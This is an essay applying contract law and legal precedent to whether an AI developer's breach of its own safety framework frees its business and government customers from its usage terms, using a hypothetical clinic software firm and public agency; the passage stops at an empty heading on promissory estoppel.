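# Whether a Developer's Breach of Its Safety Commitments Releases Deployers and Regulators from Its Terms

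## The developer's documents and the question they raise

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually publish two sets of rules. The first lists the dangerous abilities the company will look for in a new model and the protections it will put in place before release. The second lists what customers may and may not do with the model. If a company breaks the rules it set for itself, must its customers still follow the rules it set for them?

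The question involves three parties. A *developer* is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A *deployer* is a private or public organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or work, such as a hospital software firm or a tax office. A *regulator* is a public body with legal powers over developers. A government department that buys a model but does not regulate its developer is a deployer, even if another government office does regulate that developer.

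### What the developer promises and what it forbids

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

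The core of a framework is usually a conditional promise: if a model turns out to be able to do X, the company will do Y before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a plain example. OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well defended target. For such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it lets outsiders use it. (That wording may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

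It is less clear to whom the company makes this promise. No other party signs a safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and explains its aim "from the perspective of the world at large", a broad audience that cannot sue. Customers also have no role in OpenAI's process, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

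Parts of the promise are also deliberately non-binding. Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to meet some of those recommendations anyway, but it will not commit to following them alone. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They concluded that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. Lawmakers have begun to make some of these commitments legally binding, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document for its legal duties in California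 and the European Union.

*Usage terms* are the contract terms and policies a developer uses to limit what others may do with its model. They usually come with the *licence*, the permission to use the model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey of 30 developers, Klyman explained that companies make these limits binding by writing them into their terms of service or licences.

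Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force from 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, lets a business use Claude, Anthropic's model, to help diagnose a patient or recommend a treatment only if a qualified person reviews the recommendation before the patient gets it and someone tells the patient that AI had a part in it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also rule out automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. For government customers, Anthropic may write a contract with tailored limits, and OpenAI wants to approve any national security use in advance. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary gave Anthropic a few days to relax its limits, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported.

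A deployer accepts the usage terms in return for a model, while the developer announces its safety framework on its own. But Anthropic thinks that, to stop small groups from doing catastrophic harm with a model, a developer will likely need measures that include restrictions on the model's behaviour and quick detection of *Usage Policy* violations. On this view, holding customers to the terms is one way a developer keeps its models safe. This is a problem for the idea that a lapse in safety should free customers from the terms.

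### How a developer controls use

A developer has roughly four means of making its limits stick, and they depend on the customer's cooperation to very different degrees.

Contractual limits depend heavily on the customer's willingness to follow them. Customers have agreed to the limits and mostly keep to them, but if one does not, the developer has to find out and then complain, negotiate or sue. Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforce their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

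Intellectual property law is a separate tool because it does not depend on the customer's agreement. Someone who copies a model outside the terms of its licence may infringe copyright or misuse a trade secret, and the developer can sue even people who never signed anything. It is unclear how much this helps with AI models. A trained model consists of *weights*, a long list of numbers set during training, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them. Klyman also noted that the use restrictions in one well-known family of AI model licences were still legally untested. Like contract law, intellectual property law relies on a judge for enforcement, and a determined customer can carry on until the judge acts.

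The developer can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. Klyman distinguished these rules for the model's behaviour from rules for the user's. The distinction matters here because a refusal needs no one's cooperation, so to the extent that it works, it restricts even a customer who thinks the contract is void. But refusals can't enforce every rule. A model that can decline to write malicious software still can't see whether a doctor read its answer before the patient did, so a rule like Anthropic's on medical review has to depend on the contract, the customer's good faith and whatever monitoring the developer can add.

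Both companies also reserve the right to cut off a customer's access without first getting a court order. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and the customer can appeal.

Both technical means are reliable only while the developer, or a cloud company that cooperates with it, runs the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computers unless it built in a mechanism for that. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey publish the weights of their main models for anyone to download, so they have largely given up this kind of control.

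Winning the legal argument may change little in practice for a customer who reaches the model over the internet, because the developer can still cut off access and leave the customer to argue about money. If the customer has its own copy, the developer has little besides legal and moral arguments to hold it to the terms.

### Breach, amendment and disputes over wording

People who complain that a developer "broke its safety commitments" can mean one of three things, which may have quite different consequences for a customer.

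A *breach* is conduct contrary to a commitment while that commitment is in force. Breaches vary in size, and Anthropic's log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) contains a small example. The log reproduces an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first edition of its policy. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was still a breach, though few people would think it releases anyone from an obligation.

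An *amendment* is a change to a commitment that the developer makes before acting against the old wording. After the late tests, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, but the new interval applies only to later tests, so the earlier ones still count as late. Many amendments are harmless. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records, for example, that the company removed a goal from its roadmap on 19 October 2026 because it had met it. Other amendments weaken a commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed under its original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in its rewrite of 24 February 2026, and The Indian Express reported that the company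 would no longer halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which people relied, while thanking it for announcing the change in advance. Under the definitions used here, the rewrite is an amendment and not a breach, provided that Anthropic kept to the old text until the day it replaced it. The complaint about reliance is still serious, and it exposes a weakness in the distinction between amendment and breach. A developer that sees it is about to miss a requirement can delete the requirement the day before and, on paper, breach nothing. How much protection this should give the developer depends on why a breach matters, and the positions described below disagree about that.

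The remaining case is a dispute over what the framework's wording requires, in which the developer says it complied and someone else reads the same sentence differently. Anthropic's 2024 review includes an example. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with a different test of how well its models work unaided, and later conceded that the old text could be read as requiring it to update the policy as well. It also called its definition of the three-month interval ambiguous, so even the late tests raise this problem to a small degree. OpenAI's framework leaves much more room for dispute. The company undertakes not to release a "High" model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two honest engineers could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently". Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to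 decisions as large as pausing development. In practice, customers should probably expect disputes of this kind, since a developer accused of a breach can usually cite some wording in its defense.

### Firm A and Agency B

To keep the arguments comparable it helps to have one case in which the breach is beyond dispute. The following one is invented.

A hypothetical developer has published a safety framework that bars it from releasing any model it rates "high" for cyber risk without a named safeguard. The developer rates its new model high, then releases it without that safeguard and without amending the rule. Because the framework specifies the safeguard by name, the breach is not a matter of interpretation. By contrast, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

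Firm A sells software to clinics and uses the new model over the internet. It has paid $1.2 million in advance for twelve months and has agreed not to use the model for medical decisions without a clinician. Agency B is a public body that runs its own copy of the model on its own computers. It has agreed not to use the model to track people without their consent. B's engineers could retrain the copy to do whatever they like, and the developer cannot turn it off, so only the contract limits B's use of it.

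The missing safeguard would have protected strangers from hackers, which is unrelated to what either customer promised. A's promise protects patients, and B's protects the people it might otherwise watch. None of these people had any part in the breach, and they would bear much of the risk if A and B were released from their promises.

*Release* is the ending of a duty that a deployer or public body owed to the developer. A needs to know whether it may leave and get back its money for the unused months and, separately, whether it may keep using the model without the clinician. Someone might well say yes to the first and no to the second. B already has what it needs, so its question is whether it may now use its copy for the tracking it had agreed to forgo, and whether it may keep the copy at all. A regulator has signed no usage terms, but it owes the developer other duties, such as fair procedure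 and care with the confidential material the company has handed over, and it needs to know whether the breach weakens any of them. If the regulator also buys the model for its own staff, it is in the same position as B with respect to that purchase.

No known court ruling decides these questions, and no published paper appears to answer them directly. This report therefore applies general contract law and political philosophy to AI companies, and its conclusions about them are not settled law.

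Four positions are on offer:

- The safety framework and the usage terms are separate promises, so that breaking the one leaves the other exactly as binding as it was.
- A serious enough breach releases the customer, as it would under an ordinary commercial contract, provided that the safety commitment was part of the bargain.
- A developer's right to set limits for others depends on its keeping the limits it set for itself, and a developer that breaks them loses that right whatever the contract provides.
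- Limits on what public bodies may do were never the developer's to impose, because that authority belongs to the state and its laws, and so for Agency B the breach is beside the point.

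## The view that the safety framework and the usage terms are separate promises

The simplest answer to Firm A and Agency B is that the developer broke no promise to them. Neither customer gave anything in return for the framework, and the developer did not publish it in return for anyone's good behaviour.

Ordinary commerce often works this way. Suppose a coffee chain announces that it will pay farmers a minimum price and then pays them less. A customer who chose the chain for that reason can fairly feel cheated and go elsewhere, but she still owes for the cup she ordered, because her motive for buying was not a term of the sale. Contract lawyers distinguish motive from *consideration*, which is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other side's promise.

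A public statement can become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and the English Court of Appeal made it pay. Readers could accept that offer by using the smoke ball, but a developer that publishes a safety framework asks nothing of its readers in return, so there is no offer for a customer to accept.

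There are also practical reasons to keep the promises separate. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has followed its safety framework, so a customer whose duties depended on this would have to guess, and could break its contract by guessing wrong. One lapse by the developer could also release thousands of customers at once, including some whose usage terms forbid the misuse that the missing safeguard should have prevented.

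### Independent and dependent promises

English judges once assumed that the promises in a contract were independent of each other. In *Nichols v Raynbred* (1615), a man who had promised to deliver a cow for fifty shillings could sue for the money without showing that he had delivered the cow. If he had not delivered it, the buyer had to bring a separate lawsuit.

*Kingston v Preston* (1773) changed the approach. Preston, a silk dealer, agreed to hand his business over to his employee Kingston and a partner. Kingston was to pay in instalments and provide good security for the payments. He did not provide adequate security, but sued when Preston kept the business. Lord Mansfield ruled for Preston, because the purpose of the security was to spare Preston from having to rely on Kingston's word.

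Mansfield distinguished three kinds of promises. If two promises are *independent*, each side must perform even if the other does not, and can sue for any loss. If one promise is *dependent* on another, the duty to keep it arises only once the other side has performed, as Preston's duty to hand over the shop depended on the security. In the third kind, both sides must be ready to perform at the same moment, as when a buyer pays cash for goods. Mansfield held that judges should decide which kind applies from what the parties evidently meant, not from technical phrasing.

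Mansfield soon limited when one promise depends on another. In *Boone v Eyre* (1777), Boone had sold a plantation in Dominica together with the people enslaved on it, and Eyre refused to keep up the yearly payments, arguing that Boone had lacked good title to those people. Mansfield answered that where a promise covers only part of the exchange, and money can make up for the breach, the other side must still perform and claim damages. Otherwise, a defect in title to a single enslaved person would have cancelled the entire debt. The same worry applies to small lapses by AI companies, such as Anthropic's late round of testing.

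Modern judges tend to treat the two sides' promises in a contract as dependent on each other. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US contract law, they treat everything one side promised as given in exchange for everything the other side promised, unless the parties clearly intended something else. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that its promises are separate. If the developer had promised Firm A in their contract that it would follow the framework, a judge would probably start by assuming that A's duties depended on the developer keeping that promise, and the parties would then argue about how serious the breach was.

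The separate-promises view needs the framework to be outside the contract altogether, not just an independent promise within it. "Dependent" and "independent" describe promises exchanged in a single agreement, and a promise outside the agreement is normally neither. This position is even better for the developer. The customer must keep to the terms in either case, but it can claim damages if the developer breaks an independent promise, and has no contract claim if the promise was never in the contract.

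### What two developers put in their contracts

Whether a safety framework is outside the contract depends on the contract's wording. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its models, and OpenAI has an equivalent services agreement. The details of OpenAI's agreement below come from the May 2025 edition. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Agreement supersedes all prior agreements* (2026) reproduces the opening of its entire-agreement clause, and that opening is identical to the one in the May 2025 edition.

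| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of the safety framework | None | None |
| Entire-agreement clause | Yes; it takes in the usage policy, the price page and other listed documents | Yes; it takes in order forms, usage policies and two other sets of policies |
| Who may change the terms | Anthropic alone, usually on 30 days' notice; any other change needs both signatures | OpenAI alone, with at least 30 days' notice of most changes it judges material; order forms that both sides have already signed are largely protected |
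| Warranties | Service supplied "as is"; Anthropic disclaims all implied warranties | Service supplied "as is", except that it must materially match its documentation |

An *entire-agreement clause* is a statement by both parties that their whole bargain is in the contract and the documents it names. It is meant to stop either party from later treating a brochure, an email or a sales call as a term. Anthropic's list of included documents has its price page and its policy on which countries it serves, but not its safety policy, so Anthropic probably did not mean to promise customers the safety policy.

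OpenAI's clause displaces "prior or contemporaneous" communications, so it does not cover a framework that OpenAI publishes after the customer signs. This gap is of limited help to the customer, because the new framework must still become part of the contract. OpenAI can update the agreement and its listed policies by posting new versions, but the framework is not one of those policies.

Anthropic's terms also disclaim warranties arising from "trade use". A *warranty* is a seller's promise about what it supplies, and the law adds some warranties to a sale even if nobody mentions them. The disclaimer rules out a customer's argument from trade use that following a published safety framework has become so normal among leading developers that every sale of a powerful model implies a promise to follow one.

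These two companies are fairly typical. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 widely available tools. A large majority disclaimed warranties and excluded promises made outside the terms, and the overwhelming majority let only the provider change the terms at any time. Newman and Sawicki consider much of this abusive and want lawmakers to void some of the most one-sided terms. If lawmakers voided the clauses that exclude outside promises, the separate-promises view would lose one of its main supports, though a customer would still have to show that the framework was a promise to that customer.

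Each contract contains a phrase that a customer could try to use against the developer. Anthropic and its customer each warrant that performing the contract "will not violate any of its corporate rules". If Firm A had signed these terms, it could argue that a safety framework is a corporate rule and that the developer violated it by supplying the new model at all. The argument has some basis, since the words are broad and Anthropic does not define them. But they appear next to a warranty that each party has authority to sign, so "corporate rules" most naturally means by-laws and similar documents. Judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would have helped Firm A, but Anthropic's terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter.

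OpenAI's one real warranty is that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The agreement defines that word as documentation that OpenAI gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available", and a safety framework is a public document. But people normally use "documentation" for the manuals that explain how a product works. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), part of the same contract, suggest this narrower meaning, since they require customers to use its programming interface in line with the documentation on its developer site. A framework also mostly describes how the company will behave, so a customer would do better with a *system card*, the report a developer publishes about a particular model's tests and safeguards. If the card for the new model listed a safeguard that was missing, the service would fail to match a document about the service itself.

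Both arguments are unlikely to succeed, and success would bring less than a customer might hope. Under either contract, a customer ending the agreement for a material breach must give notice and allow the developer 30 days to fix the breach, which it might do by adding the missing safeguard. If it does not, the agreement ends and the customer loses access. An Anthropic customer can leave at any time without giving a reason, so proving a breach would mainly strengthen its claim to money. An OpenAI customer has more at stake. Its fees are normally non-refundable, a rule that ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* also quotes from the 2026 edition. Under the 2025 edition, any unpaid part of a minimum commitment is due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ends it for cause.

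The public may never learn how a tribunal reads these phrases, because both companies send most disputes to private arbitration. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms they examined. They worry that such clauses will slow the development of AI law, and this seems likely to include the law on the effect of a broken safety framework.

### Third-party beneficiaries

A customer that cannot get the framework into its own contract might try to enforce it as an outsider. The classic American case is *Lawrence v Fox* (1859). Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised Holly that he would pay the money to Lawrence, whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox did not pay. New York's highest court let Lawrence sue Fox, although they had no contract with each other. Lawrence was a *third-party beneficiary*, someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties meant it to benefit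 that person.

Firm A has no one in Holly's position. The doctrine requires a contract between the developer and someone else, and a developer does not contract with anyone by publishing a framework on its website.

Even if the developer had also signed an agreement with a government promising to follow its framework, Firm A's claim would probably still fail. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for most customers outside Europe, and in *Goonewardene v ADP* (2019) California's Supreme Court set the test for when an outsider can sue on a contract. Benefiting the outsider must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and letting the outsider sue must fit what the parties reasonably expected. In *Martinez v Socoma Companies* (1974), the same court refused to let unemployed residents of East Los Angeles sue companies that had promised the US government that they would train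 and hire them, but fell short. A software firm that benefits from fewer cyberattacks, as everyone else does, has a much weaker claim than those residents had.

Even if Firm A won, it would not be released from its own promise about clinicians. A third-party beneficiary can enforce someone else's promise, but Firm A would still need a separate reason why its own had ended. In Lawrence v. Fox, for example, Lawrence won $300 from Fox, but the case did not cancel Lawrence's own debts.

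OpenAI's agreement also provides that non-parties have no right to sue under it. The clause is aimed at people such as Firm A's patients, who might want to enforce A's contract with OpenAI. It does not affect what A could claim under an agreement between OpenAI and a government.

### Writing the framework into the contract

The main objection to this view is that it ignores how developers win business. Some customers choose a developer because of its safety record, and developers know this. It seems too convenient for a company to advertise its safety policy to buyers and then, after breaking it, say that it was addressed to the public in general rather than to them.

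Defenders of the separate-promises view can reply that a customer who cares about the framework can ask for the contract to include it. Businesses do this with other public documents. For example, OpenAI's data protection terms are a separate document that "supplements, and is incorporated into" its services agreement (OpenAI, 2025).

The closest existing model is a clause on information security in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement. The clause binds OpenAI to its "Security Measures", a public document on its website that covers matters such as multi-factor authentication for its staff. OpenAI may update the document, but if an update materially weakens the security of the services as a whole, the customer has five business days to end the agreement. The agreement's usual exclusion of liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, does not apply if OpenAI breaches this clause.

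No published contract appears to do the same for a safety framework. Large customers negotiate in private, so such a clause may exist, but nobody outside those deals can check. In plain words, it might read like this:

> The developer will follow its safety framework, in the edition attached to this agreement, for every model it supplies to the customer. In particular, it will not supply a model that it has rated "high" for cyber risk unless the safeguard named in the framework is working. The developer will tell the customer within five days if it breaks this promise or changes the framework. If it does not correct a breach within thirty days, or if a change weakens the framework as a whole, the customer may end this agreement and recover its payments for the unused months. The customer will follow the usage terms for as long as it uses the model. This clause overrides any conflicting term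 in this agreement, including the entire-agreement clause and the "as is" clause.

Attaching a particular edition of the framework stops the developer from changing its promise by editing its website. The right to leave after a weakening change deals with last-minute amendments. The sentence about cyber risk is included because much of a typical framework is too vague to enforce, and a customer should pick out the few commitments an outsider could check. The duty to report matters just as much, since a customer is unlikely to discover a missing safeguard on its own.

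The sentence about usage terms settles in advance whether a breach releases Firm A from them. With it, A could leave and get a refund for the unused months, but could not keep using the model without a clinician. A could instead ask for a clause that suspends the clinician rule while the safeguard is missing. There seems to be little reason for a developer to agree to that, or for A's patients to want it to.

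The clause also has to go in the right document. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement gives first priority to the order form, which records what a particular customer is buying. It treats any conditions in a customer's own purchase order as void, so a safety clause placed there would have no effect.

The strength of the reply depends on the customer. Public bodies can often get different wording. Anthropic has a separate version of its commercial terms for US agencies that buy through the federal government's central purchasing schedule. In one set of terms for government buyers, OpenAI tied the customer to its policies as they stood on the contract's effective date, which protects the customer from later changes. An agency with that influence could reasonably ask for a safety clause, and if Agency B had the chance and did not take it, B can hardly claim that the framework was part of its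 bargain.

Firm A may never have had the chance to negotiate. A small company usually accepts the standard terms by clicking a button, and $1.2 million a year may not be enough to make a large developer rewrite them. Firm A's own customers have even less opportunity to bargain over the developer's safety policy. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows three software agreements in which the seller binds its customers to the current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. A clinic that signs one accepts Anthropic's restrictions through its contract with the seller. For customers like these, "you should have asked" is a weak answer. Their better complaint may be that the developer misled them into signing, which an entire-agreement clause does not necessarily defeat.

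## The view that a serious breach releases the customer

On this view, when an AI developer seriously breaks a safety commitment, its customer has the same right as a café whose baker keeps delivering mouldy bread. The café can stop paying and refuse the next delivery without suing first, and if the problem is bad enough, it can find another baker. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a set of readings for law students, explains that this right matters in practice because self-help costs far less than a lawsuit.

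Most people who hold this view can accept that a safety framework on a website is not automatically a promise to customers. They need to show that the commitment became part of the contract, or at least that it led the customer to sign. The legal doctrines of material breach, express conditions, misrepresentation and promissory estoppel might help, but each requires different proof, and not all of them end the contract.

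### Material breach

A *material breach* is a failure serious enough to let the other party stop performing. Under section 237 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, such a failure suspends the other party's remaining duties at first, and ends them if the failure goes uncorrected for too long.

In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a builder is putting up a $50,000 house when the owner misses a $5,000 monthly payment. The builder may stop work. If the owner offers the money a week later, the builder probably has to return, though he can claim for the delay. If a month passes without payment or explanation, it may be too late, in which case the builder can leave for good and sue. Under Section 242, how long the injured party must wait depends partly on whether waiting would stop that party from finding a replacement.

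Section 241 sets out five factors, rather than a formula, for deciding whether a failure is material. New Jersey Courts reproduce them in a model jury instruction. The table applies them to Firm A, which paid $1.2 million in advance for a year's use of a model that the developer released without a required cyber safeguard. The middle column assumes that the contract requires the developer to follow its framework but sets no rule for what happens if it does not. The last column assumes that the framework is outside the contract and that A has found another contract term that the release breached.

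| Factor | Framework in the contract | Framework outside it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit A loses | Possibly a lot, if A bargained for the safeguard | Little, since the model still does A's work |
| How well money can make up for the loss | Badly; the loss is hard to price | Fairly well, if the fault has a price |
| How much the developer forfeits if A leaves | Little | Little |
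| How likely the developer is to correct the failure | Depends on its response | Depends on its response |
| Whether the developer acted in good faith | No; it knowingly broke a promise to A | Less clear; the promise it knowingly broke was to the public |

The last column depends on that assumption because section 237 applies only to performances that the two sides agreed to exchange. If the developer has not breached its contract with A, there is no failure to assess, even if the release was reckless.

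According to *Suspend performance or terminate a contract for material breach under US law*, an online legal guide, the first factor is often decisive. A's case is also weakest on this factor. The missing safeguard protects strangers from hackers, and A's software works as well as it did before, so the developer will argue that A has lost nothing it paid for.

A's best reply is that it paid for the safety promise too. Bruner and O'Connor, in *Construction Law*, quote a ruling under which materiality depends partly on how the parties bargained for the contract. If A turned down a cheaper rival to get the safety clause, or refused to sign until the developer added it, the developer can hardly call the clause unimportant. If A's lawyer copied the clause from a template and neither side discussed it, A's position is much weaker.

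The second factor helps A. A cannot easily put a figure on the increased risk that somebody else gets hacked, and under the *Restatement* this difficulty counts towards materiality, because damages that A cannot prove will not compensate it. Standard terms further restrict what A can recover, since Anthropic and OpenAI both generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months and usually exclude lost profits.

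Bad faith does not by itself make a breach material. In another of the *Restatement*'s examples, a contractor builds a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a cover over a compressor. Another builder could do it for $300. The breach is not material despite the contractor's bad faith, so the owner must pay the outstanding $40,000 minus damages for the cover. Firm A likewise can't win just by showing that the developer broke its word on purpose.

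If the framework were part of the contract, the result would probably depend on what the developer did next. If it added the safeguard within a week or two, A would struggle to prove a material breach. If it defended the release and left the model unchanged, A would have the stronger argument.

A's refund might still be only partial. When the parties' performances divide into matching parts, the side in breach can usually keep the price of the parts it delivered. In an Open Casebook example, a supplier agrees to provide 23 films for $23,000 and delivers 14. A court may let the supplier recover $14,000, and the customer can claim damages for the rest. If A left after three months, the developer could similarly argue that it should keep $300,000 and return $900,000. To get more back, A would have to show that three months of service without the promised safeguard was worth less than $300,000.

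### The English test

English law is relevant even though both companies are American, because Anthropic's terms put customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law, and Irish judges often treat English contract decisions as persuasive. The leading English decision on serious breach is the Court of Appeal's *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961).

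In 1957 Kawasaki, a Japanese company, hired a 25-year-old cargo ship for two years. The owners had promised a ship fit for ordinary cargo service, but they supplied too few engine-room staff, and the chief engineer drank and neglected his work. After repeated delays the ship reached Osaka in late May and then needed repairs until mid-September. Kawasaki cancelled the hire in June.

The owners had plainly broken the contract, but the court held that Kawasaki had no right to cancel, and Kawasaki had to pay £184,743. Lord Justice Diplock asked whether the breach had deprived Kawasaki of "substantially the whole benefit" the contract was meant to provide. It had not, because about seventeen months of the hire remained and the ship was by then fit to sail.

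Diplock's reasoning fits safety frameworks well. Lawyers had tended to sort contract terms into *conditions*, where any breach lets the other side leave, and *warranties*, where a breach leads only to damages. He thought a promise of seaworthiness was neither, because an owner could break it with a trivial defect or with one that was bound to sink the ship. Lord Justice Upjohn pointed out that a single missing nail was technically a breach. A developer could likewise break a promise to follow a safety framework by finishing a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, or by releasing a dangerous model with no protection. It makes more sense to judge each breach by its consequences than to decide in advance that every breach releases the customer or that none does.

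Firm A would probably fail this test, because it still has a working model, which is most of what it wanted. It might pass if the breach harmed its own business, for example if its clinics' insurers refused to cover software built on the model and the clinics stopped using it.

Under English law A could also end the contract if the developer showed by its conduct that it no longer considered itself bound by it, which lawyers call *repudiation*. If the developer had promised A to follow a particular edition of its framework and then announced that it would no longer follow the safeguard rule, the announcement might release A even though the missing safeguard did not. If the developer instead apologised and set a date for the repair, repudiation would be much harder to prove.

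### Express conditions

A customer can avoid arguing over whether a breach is serious by making the safety commitment an *express condition*, an event that must happen before the customer owes a particular duty. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a merchant agrees to pay for shipping his goods on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship stops at another port on the way, so the merchant owes nothing for the voyage, even though his goods reached Portsmouth.

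Because express conditions can be this harsh, judges do not find them lightly. If it is unclear whether the parties wrote a condition or an ordinary promise, and the event is within the control of the party who would lose by it, the *Restatement* prefers to treat it as a promise. Whether a safeguard is running is within the developer's control, so A would need very clear words, such as these:

> The customer owes no fee for any month in which the model lacks the safeguard named in the attached safety framework. The developer also promises to keep that safeguard working.

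The second sentence is needed because a condition is not itself a promise. Without that sentence, A could withhold the fee but could not claim for any other loss. Limiting the condition to one month's fee also helps, because a court may excuse a condition that would cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the deal. A developer that could lose a whole year's fee because the safeguard was missing for one afternoon would have a good case for having the condition excused.

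The draft does not mention the rule about clinicians. A condition affects only the duties the parties attach it to, so A could stop owing the fee for a month and still have to protect its patients for as long as it used the model.

The conditions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms favour the developer. Anthropic transfers whatever rights it has in the model's outputs "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms. In the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement, the warranty that its services match their documentation applies only when the customer uses them in accordance with the agreement. A customer that stops following the usage terms first could therefore weaken its claim about a missing safeguard. Neither company's terms make the customer's duties conditional on the developer's safety framework.

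### Misrepresentation

A contract is *voidable* if one party can choose to cancel it and have both sides return what they received. False statements can have this effect even if they never became terms, so this route does not depend on getting the framework into the contract. Under the *Restatement*, Firm A would have to show that:

- the developer made a statement that was false when A agreed to the contract;
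- the statement was either fraudulent or important enough to influence a reasonable buyer;
- it contributed substantially to A's decision to sign;
- A was justified in relying on it.

A broken promise usually fails the first requirement, because a promise is mainly about the future. Someone who says "I will repay you in June" and runs out of money in May has not lied if they meant to repay when they said it. The speaker's intention to keep the promise is the one present fact it conveys. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed money from the public, saying it was to improve the business when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The English Court of Appeal treated their false account of their intentions as a misstatement of fact. A developer that never meant to follow its framework would be in a similar position, but A would have to prove that the developer never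 meant to follow it. In *Tenzer v Superscope* (1985), California's Supreme Court required more evidence of such an intention than the defendant's failure to keep its promise.

A developer that honestly adopted a rule in January and abandoned it under competitive pressure in September did not misrepresent its intentions to customers who signed in March. This seems right even if the customers are justifiably angry. If every broken promise made a contract voidable, the doctrine of material breach would be almost pointless, because a customer could always claim that the promise had induced it to sign.

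A has a much better case if it signed after the release. Suppose the developer released the model on 1 September and left its framework online unchanged, and A signed on 15 September. The framework would then amount to a false claim about the existing product, because anyone reading it that day would conclude that a model rated high for cyber risk was on sale only because it had the safeguard.

*With v O'Flanagan* (1936) supports this argument. A doctor selling his practice truthfully told the buyer in January that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed in May most of the patients had gone. The English Court of Appeal let the buyer cancel because the doctor should have corrected his earlier statement. A developer that knows its published framework no longer describes a model, and lets a customer sign anyway, does something similar. An existing customer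 that signed a renewal or a new order after the release might also have an argument, at least about that later agreement.

A would still have to prove that the framework influenced it. A message from its purchasing team comparing developers' cyber safeguards would be good evidence. A general sense that the developer was "the safe one" would be weak evidence. Reliance on vague wording would also be weak, because a buyer can't easily show that a claim of "appropriate safeguards" was false.

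The entire-agreement clause is less of an obstacle here than it was to treating the framework as a contract term. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), borrowers signed a document giving them three months' relief from their debts, but said the lender had earlier promised them two years. California's Supreme Court let them use the alleged promise as evidence of fraud, even though it contradicted the document. They still had to prove they had reasonably relied on the promise.

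Buyers of goods have a related route. Fortnow and Kim explain in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that a company's public statements can create a warranty under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law, much of which every US state has adopted. The buyer doesn't have to show that it relied on any particular statement. But Article 2 covers sales of goods, and A uses the model over the internet, which looks more like a service. Agency B runs its own copy, so it has a somewhat better argument that it received goods, although a licence may also fall outside the ordinary law of sales. Fortnow and Kim think that, until there are industry-specific rules for AI, courts should refuse to enforce standard terms that remove these protections. That is a proposal to change the law, so A could not count on an arbitrator to adopt it.

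If A succeeded in cancelling the contract for misrepresentation, it would get its money back, probably minus the value of the service it had used. It would also lose the licence, which is part of the contract, so it could not use cancellation to get rid of the clinician rule and keep the model.

### Promissory estoppel

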